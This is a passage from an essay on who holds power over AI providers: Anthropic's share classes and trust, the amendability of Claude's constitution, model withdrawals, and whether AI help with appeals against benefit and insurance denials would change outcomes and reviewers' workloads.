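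Anthropic and the Pentagon can each claim to be defending a check on power. A company that refuses to support mass surveillance acts somewhat like an officer who refuses an order. But voters did not choose Anthropic, while they can remove a government whose military policy they dislike. Pettit's test of whether anyone can effectively contest a power applies to Anthropic as well as to the Pentagon.

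The Pentagon could at least switch to another provider. A small benefits office that had built its procedures around one model would find switching harder, and the people it assesses have no contract with the provider.

Providers can also change or withdraw a model without any dispute. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. After users protested, it restored the model to paying subscribers within days, but it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. An organisation that uses a model to make decisions may have to repeat its tests when the model is replaced. For example, an employer that has found its screening software treats career gaps fairly still knows little about how the next version will treat them.

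### Who controls the provider

If a provider's rules affect so many decisions, it matters who can change them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October in order to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share |
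| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of Anthropic's share classes is for sale. An investor who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general votes. The founders' single F share carries no right to profits, so their voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own.

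The trust is the main check on the founders. Anthropic intends its trustees to be independent experts in fields such as AI safety and public policy, with no financial interest in the company. But the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The trust would take over once enough founders had left.

This arrangement distributes authority within the company, and it may well prevent an investor from forcing Anthropic to abandon safety for profit. But it gives no vote to users, or to someone like Irene, whose job application a customer's software rejected. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects, but under Delaware law only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this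 duty.

Claude's constitution is easier to change than Anthropic's voting structure. Mowshowitz writes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not say who must approve amendments. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, because the text is a second draft at best and will need correction. That is reasonable for a new document, but it means that Claude's duty to refuse Anthropic depends on a text that Anthropic can rewrite.

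A critic in Lawfare objects to Anthropic calling its document for Claude a "constitution." A political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they govern, whereas Anthropic wrote this one mainly for Claude to read. On this view, it resembles a company's instructions to its staff, which can be strict and well meant, but which outsiders cannot enforce.

### Cheaper appeals, and more of them

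AI could also help people challenge decisions. A chatbot can tell them in a minute, in their own language, whether they may appeal and whom to contact, and can draft the letter. Ruth could ask one which documents to send with her challenge. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

Kapoor and colleagues list bans on AI legal advice among the rules that preserve the status quo at the expense of progress. Such bans protect people from bad advice, but they may leave someone who cannot afford a lawyer with no advice at all. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Models have improved greatly since then, but someone without legal training is less likely than a lawyer to notice an invented rule.

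The evidence that automated help wins appeals is thin. In 2016 the creator of DoNotPay, a chatbot that helped drivers contest parking tickets in London and New York, said it had won 160,000 of 250,000 cases (64%), but nobody knows how many of those drivers would have won without it. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A proper test would offer AI help to a random half of the people an agency refused, then compare how many in each half appealed and won.

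If such help did work, it could considerably increase both the number of denials reversed and the work of reviewing appeals. Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11.5% of the 4.1 million denials in 2024, or about 470,000. Suppose AI help raised this to 30%, and half of the additional appeals succeeded. Insurers would then reverse about 760,000 denials instead of 380,000. They would also have 1.23 million appeals to consider, which at 20 minutes each would take 410,000 hours instead of about 157,000.

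An insurer could hire more reviewers, give each appeal less time or use AI to answer. Some agencies are already considering using AI, as Nevada's plan to have it draft rulings on unemployment benefits shows. If AI writes both the appeal and the ruling, a claimant could lose without any person having thought about the case. If both sides used similar models, the one drafting the ruling might also miss whatever the one drafting the appeal missed.

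The increase in appeals would benefit everyone in one way, because an insurer that has to answer 1.23 million of them has a stronger reason to stop issuing denials it will later reverse. Easier appeals would help people like Oscar less, because they cannot risk leaving a bill unpaid while they wait.
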